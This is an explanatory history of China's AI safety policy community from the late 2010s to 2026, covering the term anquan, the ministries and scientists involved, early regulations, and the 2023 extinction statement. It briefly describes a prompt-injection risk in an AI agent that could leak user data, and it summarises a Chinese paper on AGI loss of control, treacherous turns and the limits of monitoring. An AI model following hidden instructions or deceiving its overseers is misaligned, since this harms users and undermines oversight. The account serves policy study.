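# How China's AI safety policy community formed, from the late 2010s to 2026

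## What "AI safety" means in China and who shapes policy on it

China's AI safety policy community is a small group of computer scientists, policy scholars and former officials who think that the most capable AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale, and who want the Chinese state to prepare for it. Most of them work at universities and state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the group's concerns back to the late 2010s. In February 2025 its members launched a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The group advises the Communist Party and the ministries, which make the decisions and have other goals for AI policy too, including control over what people read online,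 economic growth and less dependence on foreign technology.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese texts on AI safety use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy explained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English speakers use "safety" when something may fail by itself, such as an aircraft, and "security" when they fear an attacker. Translators from Chinese must therefore choose how to render *anquan*. The Stanford project DigiChina, in *Translation* (2019), chose "security" for a Chinese think tank's white paper, although the passage on *anquan* covers Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The newsletter ChinAI, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, keeps both words with a slash between them. Official English usage is also inconsistent. The national cybersecurity standards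 committee, TC260, used "safety" in the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* but "security" in the framework's first principle, "equal emphasis on development and security".

Most of China's binding AI rules so far have served content security, which means keeping politically or socially unwanted material out of what people publish or machines generate. Under standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released in March 2025, developers must guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" head the list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the drafting bodies had helped to write, in which advocacy of human rights counted as a possible threat to state power. Colville then asked three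 Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave only a stock statement about the government's work for ethnic cultures, and the other named some programmes but steered towards government-sponsored ones.

*Anquan* also covers the security of AI systems against attack. In March 2026 CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may follow them and leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The ministry was also concerned about misinformation, which is a content security issue. The boundary between system security and content security is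 loose elsewhere too. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led "safety" test aimed at data leaks and at hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with confidence.

Many Western researchers use "AI safety" to refer to concerns about catastrophic risk. The more technical term, "frontier AI risk", means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such harm could come through misuse, for instance if someone used a model to develop a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Scientists disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank has acknowledged the risk of loss of control but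 ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found growing evidence that Chinese scientists and parts of the leadership mean catastrophic risk when they write *anquan*. Colville is wary of that conclusion. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also helped develop the CAC's content standards, and Colville infers that they understood the pledge in the same political sense. The overlap shows that these companies accept content control as part of *anquan*, but it is weaker evidence that they mean nothing else by it, since the word can cover both content control and catastrophic risk.

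In a 2018 speech Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, called on the country to "ensure AI is safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", and senior leaders have used this stock phrase for years. It doesn't specify who should control what. It can mean that China must hold the technology securely and keep sovereign command of it, and Sheehan thinks the context long pointed to that reading. But an engineer could take the same words to mean that a system should not fail dangerously and that people should be able to stop it.

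The surrounding text can show what "controllable" means. A CNCERT official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* applied the word to an industry, in the phrase "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". CnAISDA's founders used three similar adjectives in 2025, but directly after a call for warning thresholds on systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The engineering sense, that people can control the system, fits best there. Xi was more explicit about who should have control when he called for "human control" of AI on a visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

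An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government-backed body that studies and tries to reduce risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, with testing frontier models as the institutes' core task. Several later institutes focus on more immediate problems such as privacy, bias and harmful content. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

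### Who decides

Xi sets the direction and leaves most of the detail to others. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) found no sign that he had personally managed the early AI rules, which state media did not credit to him and which lacked the uncompromising character of policies he is known to have driven. Two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, have major responsibilities for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees the CAC, and Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, handles economic planning and science. The leadership wants AI to make China richer and stronger without loosening the Party's hold on information. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on the economy and on how far behind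 in technology China believes it is.

Sheehan's 2023 study and Asia Society's mid-2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, describe many actors below that level.

| Body | Part in AI policy | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | China's cabinet; issued the national AI plan of 2017 | World leadership in AI by 2030 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Drafts most binding AI rules and clears generative AI services for release | Control of online content, and through it social stability |
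| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Funds research and sponsors ethical principles | Scientific progress, with ethical rules for researchers |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy and technical standards | A strong AI industry that works to common standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and steers investment | Data centres, chips and wide use of AI |
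| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Handles intelligence and state security | Protection from spies, data leaks, cyberattacks and subversion |

The CAC's aims follow from its ties to the Party's Propaganda Department, where its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head. Developers must register their models and assess the safety of their own services, but these tools could also serve another purpose. Ng pointed out in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that regulators could add a question about biological weapons to the self-assessments if they came to worry about that risk.

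Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote in a CAC magazine in 2026 that hostile forces use generative AI to threaten China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He called for a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) does not list loss of control among the dangers.

Influence shifts between these bodies, and the NDRC has recently gained some. On 3 November 2026, one of its officials announced that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, with safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system. Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China still had no such law, more than three years after the State Council announced plans to draft one. No single body has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society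 calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds a version of it in Washington too.

### Why professors outweigh executives

Technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy. Chinese business leaders, in Sheehan's account, are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. The CAC also borrows scholars from think tanks tied to other ministries when it drafts a regulation. Some scientists reach the top leadership, as the computer scientist Gao Wen did when he led a Politburo study session on AI. University presidents are generally Party officials, which ties their institutions to the people in power and keeps research in line with national goals.

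Companies also have some influence on policy. Tencent, the internet company, popularised "deep synthesis" as a blander term for "deepfakes", and regulators eventually used it in their rules.

In a 2023 study, Sheehan describes AI rulemaking in China as a funnel. It starts with a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of them into regulation, often after sending ideas back to earlier stages more than once. Scholars had unusual room to influence AI policy because the questions were new and technical, and ministries had not yet spent decades defending their positions. That room may well have shrunk since 2023, now that presidents discuss AI at summits.

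A policy entrepreneur is someone without the power to decide who uses expertise and connections to get the state to adopt an idea. In China such a person can draft principles for a ministry, bring a concept home from a foreign conference, or advise the Foreign Ministry, which depends heavily on outside experts for technical matters. A policy entrepreneur cannot go against Xi's expressed wishes, give orders to a ministry or make a company test its models. Asia Society notes that the leading safety experts have no formal authority to negotiate with foreign governments either. They work among officials and advisers who often repeat that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". An argument about catastrophe is probably more persuasive to this audience if it does not sound like an argument against growth.

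### The people and their institutions

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities and has trained many of the country's best AI students. He is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and foreign scientists. In 2024 he told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

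Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy and the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, went on to lead Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She has long taken part in talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, and she led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019.

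Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and signed the 2023 extinction-risk statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit.

Zhou Bowen is director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2024, Zhou first appeared publicly in that post at the city's World AI Conference and called for AI research to shift urgently towards safety.

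Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's leading university for science and engineering, has had strong American ties since its founding, and CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018 with government backing, tests models and hosts a yearly conference for Chinese and foreign scientists. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, helps the CAC with AI governance and runs safety/security assessments for which Chinese companies can register, as ChinAI described in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, connects Chinese and foreign safety experts and publishes a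 yearly survey of the field. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

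## The first warnings by Chinese scientists and the first AI rules, 2015 to 2022

Chinese scientists were writing about machines that surpass people years before China had any rules on AI. Singer and colleagues date the start of concern about safety to the late 2010s at the latest, and Sheehan dates it to about 2020. The texts of the period fit both dates, because they mark different developments. By 2018 researchers were arguing in print about whether anyone should build human-level AI, but scientists with access to the leadership began discussing the dangers publicly only around 2020 and 2021.

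### Superintelligence reaches Chinese readers

The idea that AI could be dangerous came to China from abroad, first through popular media. In June 2014 the national newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning, on American television, that AI might become a real danger in the not-too-distant future. In February 2015 a translated essay by the American blogger Tim Urban about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, spread on the messaging app WeChat. Urban compared the arrival of superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god and asked whether the god would be kind. William Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that June in *奇点理论* (2015), an article whose title asks whether "singularity theory" is science or junk. He complained that Urban's hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data behind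 them. In April 2017 Hawking told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and a blog hosted by Caixin published the speech.

In January 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later headed BAAI, wrote an article for China Reading Weekly, a newspaper about books, on whether humans could build a "super brain". The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang saw no fundamental barrier, since engineers could approximate the human brain either physically or in simulation. Such a machine's advantages over people would include better components than neurons, a growing stock of data to learn from, and the ability to run without rest and cooperate with other machines at any scale. It could also improve itself recursively, with each version designing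 a better one. Huang thought that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them.

Huang was hopeful. He expected a super brain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and he looked forward to people escaping their physical limits and joining in its evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". His article already includes recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind most later warnings, but it is weak evidence of a safety concern in 2015 because he did not conclude that the process would probably end badly.

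Stronger evidence comes from 2018, when Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a short piece, "On Strong AI," in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), which Huang wrote with Gao Wen and five others, summarizes Zhou's argument that recent progress had all come from "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks, and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at the strong kind. Zhou was worried enough about strong AI to advise against actively working on it. Huang replied in the next issue that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence, and that people should not confine themselves to weak AI while ultimate scientific questions such as the nature of consciousness remained open.

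Zhou's advice to colleagues not to build powerful AI systems reflects a concern about safety, so his piece supports the earlier of the two dates. His remedy was more drastic than most later Chinese proposals, which aim to make such systems safe rather than avoid building them. But many specialists thought the question was premature. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, wrote in 2018 that current methods were flawed and that real AI was still far away.

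Philosophers also joined the debate. Around 2018, Ding devoted an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *The Bostrom of China?*, to a translated essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on the risks of superintelligence. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had popularized the subject in the West.

China's leaders were also learning about AI from scientists in 2018, but the official emphasis was on growth. Gao Wen led the Politburo's study session that October, where Xi called for the "healthy development" of a new generation of AI, according to a state media report translated by DigiChina. The same year, the computer-vision researcher Tan Tieniu lectured the Standing Committee of the national legislature on AI's "innovative development and social impact". *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* is the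 English version of his lecture (Tan, 2018). CAICT's white paper on AI security, also translated by DigiChina, sorted AI's risks to cyberspace under network, data, algorithm and information security, categories that Chinese regulators already knew how to handle.

### Principles and foreign contacts, 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the fifteen principles cover topics common in AI ethics documents worldwide at the time, such as fairness, privacy and employment. One is that developers should keep improving the reliability and controllability of their systems. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuing research into the potential risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do the full range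 of intellectual work. This is the clearest sign before 2020 that leading Chinese institutions considered such risks worth studying. However, the principles set no limits on development and assigned no one to do the research.

Two other sets of principles followed the same year. The expert committee on AI governance attached to MOST issued eight principles on 17 June. According to Sheehan, they included respect for privacy, "agile governance" and AI that is "secure/safe and controllable". Fu Ying led the work on the other set, which, according to Singer and colleagues, also includes safe/secure and controllable AI. The phrase is as ambiguous here as in Xi's speeches. The Beijing principles are stronger evidence of concern about advanced AI because they explicitly mention AGI and superintelligence.

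Fu came to the subject through diplomacy, and her essay on AI and the international order soon appeared in English in ChinAI. Her centre holds talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, including the Brookings Institution in Washington. These talks are a track 2 dialogue, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that R. David Edelman, an American participant, had seven years' experience of such a dialogue by July 2026, so it began in about 2019. Fu's circle had therefore discussed AI risk with Americans for about four years before the first international summit on AI safety. National security is a broad subject, though, and the early talks may not have covered loss of control.

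Other contacts were more informal. Ding was then a graduate student at Oxford and the China lead for an AI governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. His weekly translations let English readers follow Chinese arguments. At the start of the 2020s Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing, which, according to Singer and colleagues, began to convene discussions of AI safety inside China. This gave interested Chinese scientists a local host for conversations that had mostly taken place in Britain and California.

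Around 2020 Andrew Yao began to mention AI safety in public talks, which helps explain why Sheehan starts the story then. Sheehan was looking for prominent scientists and policy advisers who discussed the risks in public or did technical work on them, and there was little of either before 2020. Zhou was influential in his field, but he advised leaving strong AI alone, which gave engineers nothing to work on.

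### An intelligence explosion in an engineering journal

The paper by Gao, Huang and their co-authors, published in June 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave engineers a list of things to do. The academy also funded the work through a consulting project on AI strategy, whose title combined *anquan* with a stock phrase for technology that China develops and controls itself. The seven co-authors wrote that China lagged behind the leading work abroad on AGI safety because its universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and gave little attention to making AGI safe. They were well placed to judge, and their complaint suggests that concern about safety had not spread far since the late 2010s.

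The paper assumes that an AGI would have consciousness and values of its own, and it describes three sources of danger. First, people may be unable to interpret the system. For example, a doctor who cannot tell which features of a patient led a machine to its diagnosis can judge the machine's reliability only from statistics. Second, algorithms and hardware may fail, as when a European rocket was lost because a number was too large for the hardware to store. Third, people may be unable to control an AGI that acts on its own will, and the paper discusses self-improvement as part of this danger.

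People design the initial agent and can control it well. An AGI, however, could design the rules of its own further evolution, perhaps far more efficiently than any human engineer. Each improvement would speed up the next, until the system had gone beyond human understanding. Gao and colleagues illustrate the turning point with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and the growing abilities of computers as a rising sea. The turning point comes when the sea covers the ability to design AI, and computers take over most of the designing from people.

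Gao and colleagues then ask whether people could foresee the danger. They reason that a weak AI under human control is harmless, but once a system surpasses people in every respect and has a consciousness like theirs, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. They use Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for this. Good behaviour in early laboratory tests would also be poor evidence of how the system would behave later, because an AGI is like an agent acting on an employer's behalf, except that it can work out its own strategies from what it knows.

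Gao and colleagues conclude that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic", in Sheehan's translation. They want a controlled explosion, with initial conditions that keep the outcome within what people can accept, but they do not ask researchers to stop.

Much of this comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the paper cites five times. The paper states as fact that the default outcome is doom, which Bostrom had posed as a question in one of his chapters. It also omits his argument that almost any final goal would give a very capable system reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Without some claim of that kind, it does not follow that a system beyond human control would do catastrophic harm. The system might be indifferent to people, or even benign, as Huang had hoped in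 2015.

The countermeasures fall into two stages. During research, Gao and colleagues want scientists to make models interpretable, with help from neuroscience and mathematics. They also want developers to restrict what an AGI values. Because values are hard to read from source code, they suggest explicit rules for each action the system takes. A monitoring layer, which they liken to an immune system, would check behaviour as it happens and interrupt anything that violates those values. Common standards for model design, training, data sets and safety would support these measures.

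Once AGI is in use, the problem becomes one of motivation, and the paper takes four possible approaches from Bostrom:

- Developers can write the goals down directly. Fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics leave words like "harm" undefined, though, and a system told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
- They can shape a system to have modest ambitions, so that it limits itself to a narrow range of action.
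- They can begin with an agent that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, at the risk that the motives change along the way.
- They can give the system a procedure for working out its own standards.

None of these is a finished method, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge several of the difficulties. They also recommend international cooperation and training more specialists.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper "rather meandering" and finds some of its ideas confused. The paper treats consciousness as a danger in one passage and a research goal in another. Gao and colleagues present evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then say a paragraph later that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult. Their monitoring scheme relies on people being able to recognise and interrupt a system's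 bad behaviour, even though the paper says the system may have outgrown human understanding.

The paper carried weight more because of Gao's standing than because of its originality. He directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and sat on several high-level bodies that advise the government on science and technology. As of 2024 he was the only scientist to have led a Politburo session on AI. A warning of catastrophe from someone in that position makes it easier for less senior researchers to discuss the subject without looking eccentric. The warning does not show that the leadership agreed with him, or that he thought the danger was close. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility.

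### Human control as an ethical norm

The idea appeared in a policy document three months later, when the MOST expert committee published its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" on 25 September 2021. Xue Lan chaired the committee, and Zeng Yi has been a member. Under one of the six basic norms, developers and users should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The document also makes humans ultimately responsible for what AI systems do.

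Sheehan regards the clause on human control as the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered policy discussion, but the surrounding text suggests a broader meaning. Under the same norm, people should be free to make their own decisions, to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with an AI or halt a system's operation at any time. This covers a customer who wants to leave a customer-service chatbot as well as an engineer who needs to shut down a dangerous model. That breadth probably made the clause acceptable to many readers. Xi used almost the same words about human control two years later.

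The norms were not legally binding. They came from a committee of experts attached to one ministry, and they contained no penalties and no procedure for checking whether a company complied. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they state expectations and can influence later rules, but no authority enforces them. MOST got further with research ethics in general. In March 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on ethics in science and technology, based on a MOST draft. It named AI as an area of particular concern alongside medicine and the life sciences, and dealt mainly with the ethics procedures that scientists and developers should set up themselves.

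### Binding rules for feeds and deepfakes

In September 2021, eight days before the Ethical Norms came out, the CAC and eight other Party and state bodies issued guiding opinions on algorithms. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* treats them as the start of an ambitious programme to control companies' algorithms. Two binding regulations followed. The dates and contents in this table come from Sheehan's 2023 study.

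| Document | Final version | Issuer | Duties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | 25 September 2021 | MOST's expert committee | None that anyone could enforce |
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendations | 31 December 2021 | CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator | Register certain algorithms, assess their security, let users turn recommendations off |
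| Provisions on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic content) | 25 November 2022 | CAC, MIIT and the police ministry | Register algorithms, label synthetic content, register users under their real names |

The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over news. In 2017 the Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because software rather than editors chose what each user saw. Party officials thought this weakened their power to set the public agenda. The regulation requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to manually intervene in lists of trending topics so that they reflect the government's priorities.

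Journalists and academics had documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous working conditions, and the public outcry led regulators to add protections for workers to the draft. The final version also bars excessive price discrimination and algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. Users can demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. The CAC's concerns therefore extended beyond censorship, at least where a harm was visible and had become politically awkward.

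Deepfakes worried the Party for similar reasons. The deepfake regulation requires synthetic content to follow the "correct political direction" and forbids its use for fake news. Companies must put a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public and prompt users to get consent before editing another person's face or voice.

Both sets of rules made companies assess the safety/security of their algorithms, though for recommendation systems this applied only to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise society. Developers of those algorithms had to file information on training data and deployment in a new government registry and complete a self-assessment report. According to Sheehan, these evaluations were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. They did not test for catastrophic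 risks, such as a system resisting correction or helping someone build a weapon.

This was the first clear case in which domestic priorities decided which AI risks China would regulate. Zhu and Wang's *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) appeared immediately before Gao's paper in the same issue of the engineering journal, and both papers belonged to the same strategy project. But content security already had a powerful regulator, and in December 2020 the Party leadership had called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, while the work on AGI had no comparable backing.

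Politics only partly explains why China's early rules did not address AGI. A news feed in 2021 could not have escaped human control in Gao's sense, so a test for that would have found nothing. Deepfakes were already circulating, while many Chinese scientists expected AGI to take decades. Other governments had not regulated AGI either, and China's rules were among the first binding national regulations on AI of any kind. The Party's priorities do explain why *anquan* in these evaluations came to mean mainly the control of information, and why the CAC, rather than MOST, built the system for checking it.

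Some scientists saw present-day problems as a form of lost control. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang Bo said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* translates his remark as "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." Zhang meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain. He considered deepfake fraud a serious danger already and dismissed the idea that someone might use AI to create weapons. He proposed legal limits on misuse, and rigorous evaluation and supervision from research through to use. Zhang also had a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. The dangers he listed were much closer to the CAC's than Gao's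 were.

The deepfake rules technically covered most generative AI, including text, but their drafters were mainly thinking of manipulated images, audio and video. The CAC and its partners issued the final version on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

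## ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the Beijing safety forum, January to September 2023

ChatGPT unsettled China's leaders because it showed how far ahead American companies were. Singer and Sheehan write that many in the Party had believed China had largely caught up, since its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the month before ChatGPT came out, and nobody yet knew how much damage this would do. Chinese policy debate in early 2023 was therefore mostly about catching up.

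The chatbot also made general-purpose AI look much closer than it had in 2021, when Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun wrote about an intelligence explosion. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). At a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin in June 2023, covered in Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯* (2023), he called ChatGPT the first software to pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He also thought generative AI offered a route to AGI. People who agreed had reason to worry about AGI's dangers sooner. Sheehan found that Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of the year.

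### The first public voices

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Zeng Yi and Huang, who was then running BAAI.

Zeng explained why on 12 May in Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai newspaper. Companies were rushing to build large models, he said, but few people were discussing how to prevent harm, and generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought six months would be too short to prepare but much better than nothing. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent. Most of his examples were present-day problems, such as fabricated content that destroys trust, or organisations that let software replace human decision-makers although it cannot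 bear responsibility. He described models like ChatGPT as information-processing tools with no real understanding.

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Xue Lan's governance institute at Tsinghua, was calmer in an article on the same newspaper page. He compared AI with cars, which had brakes before they were widely sold and got airbags about a century later. He admitted AI was moving unusually fast but expected regulators to keep adjusting as they had with earlier technologies. Liang and Zeng agreed that current models fell far short of human intelligence, so they disagreed mainly about whether ordinary regulation could keep up.

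Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, spoke mostly about the benefits of large models at a Beijing technology forum on 26 May, but he also called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #1* that it knew of no earlier public mention of that danger by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted countries with advanced AI to write rules together. He added that a country has to reach the card table before it has any say in them, which was also an argument for building stronger models.

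Outsiders can't easily tell how sincere such remarks are. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts talk about AI safety to be seen as farsighted technologists on the world stage, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. It says they are probably not mainly performing for foreigners, because most of their statements are in Chinese and address Chinese audiences. Since 2015, Huang had been writing about machines that surpass people, and Zeng defended the pause in a domestic newspaper. Li's brief remark is much weaker evidence of concern.

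### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

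TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan among more than 370 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's list on 31 May also included a fourth signatory with a mainland Chinese affiliation, Brian Tse of Concordia AI. By October 2024 the center had added at least five more.

| Signatory | Affiliation given | Listed by |
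|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of AIR, Tsinghua University | 31 May 2023 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 31 May 2023 |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | 31 May 2023 |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | 31 May 2023 |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company | October 2024 |
| Jianyi Zhang | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | October 2024 |
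| Hongwei Qin | Research director, SenseTime | October 2024 |
| Hongyi Zhang | Research scientist, ByteDance | October 2024 |
| Hengjin Cai | Professor, Wuhan University | October 2024 |

That makes four early signatories and nine in all. Three scholars at Hong Kong universities also signed: the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen at the start, and the law professor Bryan Druzin later. These are minimum counts, because CAIS did not display every name at once. They are also based on affiliations, which don't establish where a person works or their citizenship.

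The group was small, and several of the most influential people in Chinese AI policy were not in it. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Gao Wen and Huang do not appear on the list as CAIS displayed it in October 2024. Singer and colleagues write that leading Chinese academics and industry leaders signed. That description is more accurate for the academics than for the industry signatories, since Ya-Qin Zhang had left Baidu and those from SenseTime and ByteDance were researchers.

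The Center for AI Safety wanted the extinction statement to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains that staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so a name on the list is good evidence that the person agreed to be there. The one-sentence statement gave no probability or date, called for no law or pause, and committed signatories to nothing. A Chinese scientist could sign it without asking any Chinese company to slow down, which was not true of the March letter.

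Ya-Qin Zhang easily combined the two positions in June 2023. On 8 June, he hosted a discussion of AI's risks at Tsinghua with Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the Cambridge researcher David Krueger (Tsinghua AIR, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks*, 2023). In Tianjin on 27 June, he was pleased that nearly a hundred Chinese generative AI companies had appeared in about six months, and he wanted entrepreneurs, researchers and companies to have more confidence.

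The statement mattered in China mainly because its Chinese signatories appeared alongside the heads of the leading American laboratories. Singer and colleagues argue that when prominent Chinese experts joined international statements and meetings of this kind, AI safety became a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below growth. This is plausible, because a Chinese official could dismiss one professor's worry about extinction more easily than a worry those laboratory heads shared. But the statement's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT or of the meetings that followed within weeks.

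### A day on safety in Beijing

BAAI held its yearly conference in Beijing on 9 and 10 June. On the second day, Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated a full-day forum there called "AI Safety and Alignment". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually intend. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* notes that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening ceremony, as did a deputy mayor of Beijing. Their presence gave official backing to the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show that they agreed with the speakers at the safety forum.

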